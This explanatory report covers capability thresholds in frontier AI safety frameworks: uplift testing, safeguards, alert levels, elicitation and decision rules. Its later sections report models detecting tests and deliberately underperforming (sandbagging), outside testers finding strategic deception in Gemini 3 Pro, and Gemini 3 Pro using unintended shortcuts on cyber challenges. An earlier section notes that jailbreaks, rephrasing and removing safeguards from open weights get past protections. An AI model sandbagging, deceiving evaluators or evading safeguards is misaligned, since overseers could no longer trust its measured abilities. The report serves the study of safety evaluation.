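# Capability thresholds in frontier AI safety: deciding when safeguards are required

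## Capability thresholds and the safety frameworks that use them

A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability at which an AI model requires specified safeguards. AI companies set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that explain how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find them. "Catastrophic" has a fairly settled meaning here. Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, defined it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses nearly the same figures to define "severe harm".

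Companies set capability thresholds to decide in advance, as far as possible, when a model needs safeguards, while no particular release is at stake. The decision arises when a company has finished training a model and its tests suggest, but don't prove, that the model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems. Good safeguards will take staff away from other work, may delay the release and will block some customers who meant no harm. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026 that its Astra model had reached the higher of the company's two thresholds for cyberattack ability. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and it needed stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

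### The if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. Most of the primer works through a single example, and the companies' promises have mostly the same parts as that example.

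The threat in the example is a model that gives expert advice on making chemical or biological weapons. A person with the right training could make some of these weapons on a fairly modest budget, but few people have that training, and very few of them want to kill large numbers of people. A model that could act as an expert adviser, answering questions and diagnosing a failed laboratory step from a photograph, would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model.

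Karnofsky next describes the capability that would make the threat real, which is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. These details matter because a model can greatly help a beginner while adding nothing to what a virologist already knows.

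Nobody can test directly whether a model helps novices build a weapon, because that would mean giving some of them the model and seeing who succeeds. Developers can instead set people harmless laboratory tasks that are difficult in similar ways or, much more often, ask the model questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is unlikely to perform like an expert. The developer learns much less when a model answers them well, because it may still be unable to do the real task.

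If the model has the capability, the developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting weapons advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, securely enough that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. Restrictions on use offer little protection without secure storage, since anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

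In Karnofsky's version, a developer whose safeguards are not ready must not release the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development earlier, when tests show a model getting close to the threshold. Anthropic's first policy set out a similar procedure. If a test gave warning signs before the required security was in place, the company would pause training and analyse the result. If a model turned out to have passed the threshold already, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its executives would consider deleting them.

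### Uplift and how developers test for it

The example depends on a comparison called uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with the model than without it. A chatbot that repeats a page of a chemistry textbook may give out dangerous information, but it provides hardly any uplift to someone who owns the book.

The assessment therefore depends heavily on which tools people are assumed to have without the model. In 2023 Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A model reaches its "High" biological threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines novices as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Both baselines leave out rival companies' current chatbots. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid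 a race to the bottom, in which companies would use one dangerous model to justify the next.

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers divide people of similar skill into groups with and without the model, give them the same tasks and compare how often they succeed. Such trials are slow and expensive. They are one kind of dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help with, something that could cause mass harm. Other kinds include question sets, simulated tasks and some forms of red-teaming, in which experts spend many hours trying to get harmful help out of a model. All of these can mislead if the testers fail to bring out the model's full ability. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse to answer questions on a biology test that it could have passed.

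### The main kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards change the model itself. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, or they keep the most dangerous material out of its training data. Other safeguards govern its use. Filters, often AI models themselves, check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Monitoring lets the company spot suspicious users and close their accounts. A company can also reserve a sensitive ability for people it has vetted, such as cancer researchers who need help with biology. A third kind of safeguard protects the weights from theft, which matters even for a model that the company never releases.

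None of these is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with the guidance of more than 100 experts, found that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still succeed relatively often. Users sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing the request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the others. Much of this protection is unavailable for open models, because anyone can download their weights and remove the safeguards.

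Safeguards also take a lot of work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes what Anthropic had to do to make its models even moderately resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Engineers had to build filters into the company's production systems and keep both up to date. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless work the filters blocked and decide on requests for exemptions. Partner companies that offered the models on their own platforms had to run the same filters.

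### Why capability is the trigger

A capability threshold requires safeguards only for models capable enough to be dangerous. If a company or government required them for every model, most of the effort would go into models that cannot help anyone build a weapon. Without any rule, a company would have to decide which safeguards a model needs, if any, at the moment of release, when it has the most to lose by waiting.

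The approach also had political appeal. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, set it out in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), hoping to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can support the commitment because it will soon require safeguards. Someone who expects them in several decades, or never, can support it because it will require little beyond the tests.

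This argument is good as long as the tests can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. METR stated that condition itself and warned that the science was very new, so tests might miss early signs of danger or constantly raise false alarms. Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment primer that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a given dangerous ability. If so, the old disagreement can return, because two people who accept the same threshold can interpret the same ambiguous result in opposite ways. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule out in 2025 that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards as a precaution.

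Karnofsky recommends the approach for sudden disasters that people need to prevent. Watching and reacting may work better for harms that build up through many small incidents.

Lawmakers have often used a cruder trigger, the compute threshold, under which a law applies to a model if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers can count these operations, and estimate them before training starts, without testing for dangerous abilities. But the count is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. OpenAI noted in 2025, for example, that advances in reasoning were making new abilities possible with less training than before.

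### From one policy to a dozen

METR and Paul Christiano, a researcher who had pioneered training AI models from human feedback, developed the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. It published its policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR publicly explained the idea, and credited both METR and Christiano.

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous pathogens, with each level requiring stricter measures than the one below. The company placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, which was for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate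 without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. The pathogens that require the highest biosafety level are known, but nobody had yet built a model that would require ASL-4, and Anthropic admitted to "building the airplane while flying it".

OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. That May, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined them later. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

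By December 2025, twelve of these twenty companies had published a framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Not all of them adopted the full if-then structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026.

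### What the policies were for

Looking back in 2026, Karnofsky gives three original aims for the policies. They were meant to put pressure on companies, because a company that has publicly called a kind of model unsafe without certain safeguards will try hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. They were also a testbed for regulation, because lawmakers find it easier to require something that several companies already do. And Karnofsky hoped that tying tests to specific threats would build shared knowledge of whether models were becoming dangerous and what might be done about it.

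There is some evidence that the pressure worked. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy, but he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort. He is an insider who has worked on the policy for years, and nobody can check what Anthropic would have done without it. Still, the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, so a public promise plausibly helped. As for the testbed, Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

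Karnofsky also says that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. The documents from 2023 only partly support this. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it suggested an escape clause for a company whose less careful rivals were rushing ahead. But it also listed readiness to pause among the components of a good policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. People who objected when Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026 therefore had reason to think the pause was central.

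### Who decides, and who can check

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold mostly work for the company that wants to release it. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who under its 2023 policy reported quarterly to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

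Outsiders can check little of this. Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, describe the arrangements at Anthropic as of March 2026. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and a third party reviews once a year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. The company's risk assessments get independent review only under narrow conditions, and Anthropic decides what to redact from the public versions. Williams and Freund view the policy favourably on balance, but conclude that the company will in effect be evaluating its own work.

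Other companies' frameworks have had no more scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance and no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer sets the thresholds that the statute, as quoted by METR, requires it to describe.

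*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would take that choice away from the companies. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to verify the safeguards.

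## How a threat is turned into a threshold that can be tested

Developers set their own thresholds, so how they choose them matters a good deal. The early frameworks explained little about this, as Karnofsky (2024) pointed out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He did not fault the companies, since thorough research could have taken years, but he tried to supply some of the missing reasoning. Google DeepMind has since published a fair amount of its own reasoning.

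To set a testable threshold, a developer first describes how someone might cause mass harm, identifies what stops most people from doing it now, and specifies the model capability that would remove that obstacle. The developer then chooses tests that can serve as proxies for that capability, sets an alert level below the threshold as a safety margin, and decides how often to repeat the tests.

### From past attacks to a critical level

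The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) are "critical capability levels". Without safeguards, a model at one of these levels could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To define a level, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to them.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company turned the threat of cyberattacks into a testable threshold. Staff studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and self-spreading worms. They split each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to doing the damage. For each attack, they asked one or two specialists what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might foreseeably automate.

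A major cyber attack takes skilled people a lot of time, which limits who can carry one out. A model becomes dangerous when it does enough of that work to let more people carry out such attacks. Google DeepMind identified four skills that matter most: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. A model reaches the critical level when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause severe additional expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI.

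The numbers for each attack come from only one or two specialists, which is a weak basis, and the threshold itself includes none of them. The framework does not define how much uplift is "sufficient" or how much harm is "severe". In practice, the company's cybersecurity experts judge both from the test results.

The derivation is weaker still for AI research, where there are no past disasters to study. Google DeepMind's concerns include AI progress that could outpace the institutions overseeing it, and an untrustworthy model that could subtly subvert the research it helps with. The company set the levels where its researchers saw, overall, a meaningful need for stronger safeguards, and does not try to calculate how much a model would add to these risks. Its cyber and AI-research thresholds are worded similarly, but only the cyber threshold draws on a record of real attacks.

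### Which abilities deserve a threshold

A developer could write a threshold for almost any worrying ability. Karnofsky calls the ones that deserve it "tripwires" and proposes five criteria for choosing them:

- There is a plausible account of how a model with the ability, if widely available, would endanger society beyond the risks it already faces.
- Cutting the risk to a low level might require difficult safeguards. If cheap ones would do, a developer can add them as soon as the risk seems at all likely.
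- The potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looks for a "nontrivial" chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a "substantial" chance of one costing over $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a very hard test.
- The ability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion rules out many threats, because Karnofsky counts only the damage that remains after society has responded. He gives fraud as an example. A model might be very good at it, but the first wave of cases could lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI, before losses became enormous. Society would have much less time to adapt to a pandemic.

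He also mostly considers models with the skills of a human expert who works remotely. Such a model can write code, make plans and use the internet, but cannot act as a spy in person. If one ability would give early warning of several others, he keeps only that one.

Six candidates remain. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a nonexpert on making one, and helping a moderately resourced state program make far more damaging ones. Two concern cyber operations: greatly strengthening a moderately resourced state program, and dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws. The last two are making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, and automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

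Karnofsky offers all this as a sketch. The terms "nontrivial" and "substantial" don't specify probabilities, and when he wrote, nobody had published an in-depth threat model for any of the six. In principle, he wants the expected damage that safeguards prevent to outweigh their downsides, including delays to useful AI, but nobody can make that comparison with much confidence. Still, the criteria give a reason for leaving an ability out, and anyone who disagrees can say which criterion he has misapplied.

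### Tests that stand in for the ability

Karnofsky calls the hard test in his fourth criterion a limit eval. It is the hardest test of an ability that anyone could, in principle, run and use within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might coach an amateur through the whole of a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Few developers would want to run that test on every model, but once they have described it, they can design tests that are easier to run and that measure abilities a model would need to pass it.

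Here too, a developer learns much more when a model fails an easy-to-run test than when it passes. A model that passed the limit eval might still be harmless outside the laboratory, but the developer would have no practical test left to show this. Karnofsky thinks developers should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and act accordingly.

Google DeepMind's cyber tests follow roughly this pattern. The company and an outside partner wrote 50 challenges, 12 of them "hard", each covering a single bottleneck such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. They expected these to become too easy for models, so they then wrote 13 that simulate whole attacks. The model may have to scout a system, break in, map the network behind it and break in again. It can run commands, write programs and search the web.

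The manipulation test comes closer to measuring the harmful effect. Google DeepMind recruited 610 people online. Some talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position, and the rest read flashcards with common arguments. Researchers compared how much the groups' opinions changed and whether participants would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both did better than the flashcards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models. Even this test is a proxy, because signing a petition in an online study involves much lower stakes than the "high stakes contexts" in the company's threshold.

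For AI research, Google DeepMind used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that each take a human engineer several hours. The company treats a low score as reassuring because real research involves much more than these tasks, and a model that struggles with them is unlikely to speed up the whole field.

### Alert levels and retesting

Models can improve between tests, so a developer that acted only when a model reached the critical level could easily be too late. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below that level, meant to show that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

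In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro fell between the alert threshold and the critical level. It solved 11 of the 12 hard cyber challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but experts who read the transcripts decided it could probably have solved them without the shortcut, and counted both. That put the model over the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached. It completed none of the 13 simulated attacks from start to finish, and the company concluded that it was still below the critical level. Safeguards stayed in place as a precaution. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable still, but the company reached the same conclusion about it in February 2026, according to a passage of its model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such documents.

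The jump from 6 to 11 in one generation shows roughly how wide the margin has to be. If the company had set its alert at 10 out of 12, a model could have gone from well below that level to almost full marks before the next full assessment.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company works out how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, they may change the alert threshold instead. This is sensible if the original test was too easy, but it also lets the company respond to a warning by changing the threshold that triggered it.

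Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It can skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. A later version gets another full assessment only if it has improved enough to undermine the company's reasons for considering the model acceptable. Staff check for such improvements after each round of further training, partly with general benchmarks.

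The company's first framework, in 2024, had a more concrete aim: a new evaluation with every sixfold increase in computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. The current approach allows a faster response to a surprising result, but it gives outsiders no date or quantity for judging whether a test is overdue. METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks address how often to test.

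Companies also revise the levels. In 2025 Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the company's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At first the company could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but further analysis did rule this out. That September, in version 3 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Under the new version, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it scored higher than Deep Think on some biology benchmarks.

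The company says the new version is better calibrated to real-world harm, which may well be right, and it kept the safeguards anyway. But a reader who sees only the two verdicts might conclude that the newer model was less dangerous, without realizing that the company had changed the standard in between.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, contains a similar change. In 2025, one of the critical levels covered models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company could not rule out their "significantly undermining human control". Version 3.1 uses nearly the same words to define a "tracked capability level", a new and lower category for harm that is significant but not severe. It also drops a stricter level for models that might do this even while people monitored their reasoning. The old levels were exploratory, though, and lacked the criteria for accepting the risk that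 the new level has.

### What each level triggers

When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind has to secure the model's weights. It recommends security levels for this based on those of RAND, an American research institute. The company also has to develop and test safeguards for deployment and write a safety case, which argues that the remaining risk is acceptable in a way that others can assess. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the model is released.

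The recommended security depends on who might steal the model and what they could do with it. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google recommends security level 2+, which is meant to address insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It accepts that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but it expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks stricter security would hold back innovation too much. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams.

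There are some large exceptions. The company can accept weaker protection if it matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. When it reviews safeguards against misuse, it can also consider whether a rival's model is just as capable and less well protected, in which case releasing its own model would add little risk. This is a judgement of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that from other available models. It fits awkwardly with the threshold, which compares the model with a world that has no generative AI. A model can therefore cross the threshold and still need few safeguards because other dangerous models are already available.

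Other companies assess similar risks but group them differently. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) separates the model's behavior, which covers malicious use and loss of control, from its capabilities in three dangerous fields.

| Company and document | Risk domains | Levels and what they trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 (misuse) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Tracked level (weapons only): safeguards and a risk assessment before release. Critical level: also a safety case and security level 2+ |
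| Google DeepMind, April 2026 (AI research and misalignment) | Stealth and situational awareness; acceleration or automation of AI research | Tracked level (stealth and awareness): periodic risk assessments that also cover internal use. Critical levels (AI research): a safety case before release or high-risk internal use, and security level 3 or 4 |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
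| Anthropic, policy before February 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | AI Safety Levels, each with stricter deployment and security standards than the one below |
| xAI, April 2026 | Malicious use; loss of control; capability tests for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Test methods and results for each domain |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their documents since. The companies differ most over unreleased models. OpenAI's Critical level applies while a model is in development. Google DeepMind's deployment safeguards against misuse apply only to external releases. Its deployment safeguards for AI research also cover risky internal uses, but not further development.

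### Why a low score may not be reassuring

Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, has a large effect on the score. Google DeepMind gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt works. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent try has an 18 percent chance of solving it at least once in 10 tries and a 98 percent chance in 200. A tester who stopped at 10 would usually report that the model could not solve the problem, but an attacker may have no reason to stop there.

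Test results also depend on the tools a model has and how long it gets to reason. Google DeepMind tries to test its models with the sort of tools that people are likely to build around them, but acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into this than its own testers do. For AI research, however, it doubts that anyone will try much harder than the company itself, and it can also check whether its own work is speeding up. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared cover elicitation.

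Results also depend on which version of the model the testers use. A version trained to refuse harmful requests can score below its real capability, while a test without safeguards doesn't show whether the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards, and finds that most report only one.

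Some benchmarks stop being informative because models get too good at them, a problem Karnofsky anticipated in 2024. Google DeepMind's first cyber set could measure almost no further progress once 11 of its 12 hard challenges had been solved. The company had already retired its other cyber tests because they added little. Without the 13 harder challenges, it would have had little basis for placing Gemini 3 Pro below the critical level. The model solved none of the 13, but the company called those results preliminary, and a score of zero doesn't show how close the model came to solving any of them.

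Answering questions is also different from doing the work. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on a set of biology questions, particularly those about cloning, but not on a virology troubleshooting test. Its answers to experts' open-ended questions about weapons were mostly accurate, but they added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail that someone with modest resources would need. Outside testers found that it might save trained people some time, but that it was of little use to less trained people and sometimes made things worse for them.

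These are still judgements about text, and much laboratory skill is hard to write down. Google DeepMind describes the link between its evaluations and real-world risk as an open question. For more direct evidence, it looked at early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work, some with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others with only the internet. By then Google DeepMind was assessing a newer model. Laboratory trials are slow, so their results will probably continue to lag behind the models being assessed.

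Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would then understate its ability, and more attempts would not necessarily help. Google DeepMind tests for the skills a model would need to sandbag. In one task, the model can succeed only by detecting a limit on its output length and changing its settings to remove it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

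The company concluded that the model was very unlikely to cause severe harm this way, although outside testers had found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. A model that was good at hiding its abilities might also hide them in these tests. By October 2026, the weapons chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covered this problem under its own heading, "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

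### How the published frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI graded all twelve published frameworks that December. They took 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored every company on each criterion, with supporting quotations.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent.

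| Area | Median score | Best practice among peers, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The totals depend on criteria from a framework that SaferAI's Siméon Campos, one of the graders, had proposed earlier that year, and another group might weigh things differently. The graders checked whether a document contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. They accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The 54 percent is harder to dismiss, because each practice that counts towards it had already been written down by at least one company.

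The gap was widest in governance, where other industries offer plenty of practices to copy. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored close to zero on looking for dangers beyond familiar ones such as weapons and cyberattacks. For loss of control, the companies tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than safeguards.

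Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use vague phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing their most important actions, such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Google DeepMind's April 2026 version, which came out after the grading, added a one-paragraph description of the company's governance that does not name a responsible officer. The company "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

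### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. A risk threshold would state this directly as the probability of a defined harm. For example, a developer might say it will accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its models contribute to an attack that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold specifies only the ability that could make such an attack more likely.

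Stelling and colleagues want companies to start by deciding how much risk they will accept, and to derive their thresholds and safeguards from that limit. Companies would pair each measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, with a measurable standard for the safeguards, and use a risk model to show why the two together keep the danger below the limit. If a company states no limit, its choice of safeguards still implies one, but outsiders can hardly dispute a limit they haven't seen, and would find it harder to notice if the company later accepted more risk.

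To estimate the deaths a model might add each year, a developer could multiply four numbers that nobody knows well: the number of people who would attempt an attack, the share of them who would get past the safeguards, the increase in their chance of success, and the deaths from a successful attack. If the high estimate for each is ten times the low one, the result ranges over a factor of 10,000, for example from one death a year to 10,000, and a company could honestly claim to be on either side of almost any limit.

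Google DeepMind makes such estimates for weapons to decide which scenarios deserve most attention, but calls them highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. Karnofsky likewise expects threat modelling never to be as rigorous as people would like, which leaves a lot to judgement.

Companies probably also have a less technical reason to avoid publishing a risk threshold. It would disclose the probability of a mass killing that they were prepared to accept, and critics and courts could use that number against them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published definitions of catastrophe give the size of the harm but no probability.

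Capability thresholds avoid part of this problem, because a developer can test a model without predicting how many terrorists will use it. Some uncertainty remains, so Google DeepMind adds a safety margin. If it cannot rule out from the evidence that a model has reached a critical level, it records that finding and applies safeguards accordingly.

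## Acting early or waiting for evidence: the arguments

A developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can put costly safeguards on a harmless model or release a dangerous one without them. Regulators can make the same mistakes, and they have less information. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warned that regulators who cannot assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient, and that overconfident companies may spend too little on precautions.

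A company that adds safeguards after the first ambiguous test score will apply them to many harmless models, but if it waits for proof of danger, it will sometimes release a dangerous model without them. With a given set of tests, making one of these mistakes less often usually means making the other more often. Disagreements about when to act are mostly about how harmful each mistake is and what should happen while it is unclear whether a model is dangerous.

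### A simple decision rule

One way to decide is to compare the cost of safeguards with the average loss they would prevent. A developer should add them if

p × q × r × L > C

where:

- p is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, given the evidence so far
- q is the yearly chance of a catastrophe if the model has the capability and no safeguards
- r is the share of that chance that the safeguards remove, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect)
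- L is the loss from a catastrophe, in dollars
- C is the yearly cost of the safeguards, including delays and lost customers.

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.001, r is 0.8, L is $1 trillion and C is $100 million. If the model certainly had the capability, the safeguards would prevent an average loss of 0.001 × 0.8 × $1 trillion, or $800 million a year. They cost an eighth of that, so they are worth having once p passes 12.5 percent, even though at that point the model probably lacks the capability.

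The break-even point is low because the two mistakes have very different costs. Protecting a harmless model wastes $100 million a year. Leaving a dangerous one unprotected saves that $100 million but adds $800 million in expected losses, for a net cost of $700 million. It is therefore worth protecting up to seven harmless models in order to protect one dangerous one.

The rule includes everyone's losses, but a company pays most of C and would bear only part of L. If it expected to bear a tenth of the damage ($100 billion), the safeguards would save it at most $80 million a year. If it considered only its own interests, it would not buy them even for a model it knew to be dangerous.

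### What a better test is worth

A test is useful only if its result could change the company's decision. Suppose p is 10 percent. Without a test, the company adds no safeguards and accepts an average preventable loss of $80 million a year. A perfect test would find the capability one time in ten, and the company would pay for safeguards only then, at an average cost of $10 million a year. The test is worth the difference, $70 million a year. Its value would peak at $87.5 million at the break-even point and fall to $10 million if the company were already 90 percent sure the model was dangerous.

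Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose one flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones. If p starts at 10 percent, a positive result raises it to 33 percent and a negative one lowers it to 1.4 percent. On average, the company would spend $27 million a year on safeguards and lose $8 million a year through dangerous models that the test missed. The total is $45 million a year less than it would be without a test.

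Now suppose poor elicitation means the test flags only 60 percent of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, and that p starts at 30 percent. A negative result lowers p to about 18 percent, which is still above the break-even point. The company needs safeguards whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision. A low score rules out a capability in this sense only if it brings p below the break-even point, and a weak test may not be able to do that.

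The appeal of waiting for evidence has a theoretical basis in I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains that the theorem assumes the agent's choice does not affect which state of the world is true, and that the guarantee can fail when other players respond to that choice. Rivals and attackers do respond to AI companies' choices.

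Gathering evidence also has a cost if the public is using the model in the meantime. At a p of 30 percent, six months of testing without safeguards would cost $120 million in expected losses, while safeguards for the same period would cost $50 million. A company can therefore keep safeguards on while it waits for better evidence, and remove them if it finds nothing.

### When the loss is enormous or unknown

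The break-even point depends heavily on L. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, it moves as follows:

| Loss from a catastrophe | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | None: safeguards cost too much even if p is 100% |
| $1 trillion | 12.5% |
| $10 trillion | 1.25% |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.0125% |

The companies' definitions of catastrophe start at hundreds of billions of dollars and have no upper limit, so they cover almost this whole range. Some people count human extinction as an infinite loss, because it would prevent all future lives. Any p above zero then justifies any finite cost. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is to exist.

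A huge L also magnifies any mistake about r. There may be a small chance that a restriction makes catastrophe more likely, for example by leaving everyone dependent on a few vulnerable models, and L multiplies that chance too. The answer then depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probabilities have no sound basis either. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can model asteroid impacts, but there is no comparable record or model for extinction caused by AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of such an extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A good track record wouldn't show which forecasters to believe, because Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts,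 under one common scoring method, to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who never gives a probability below 1 percent.

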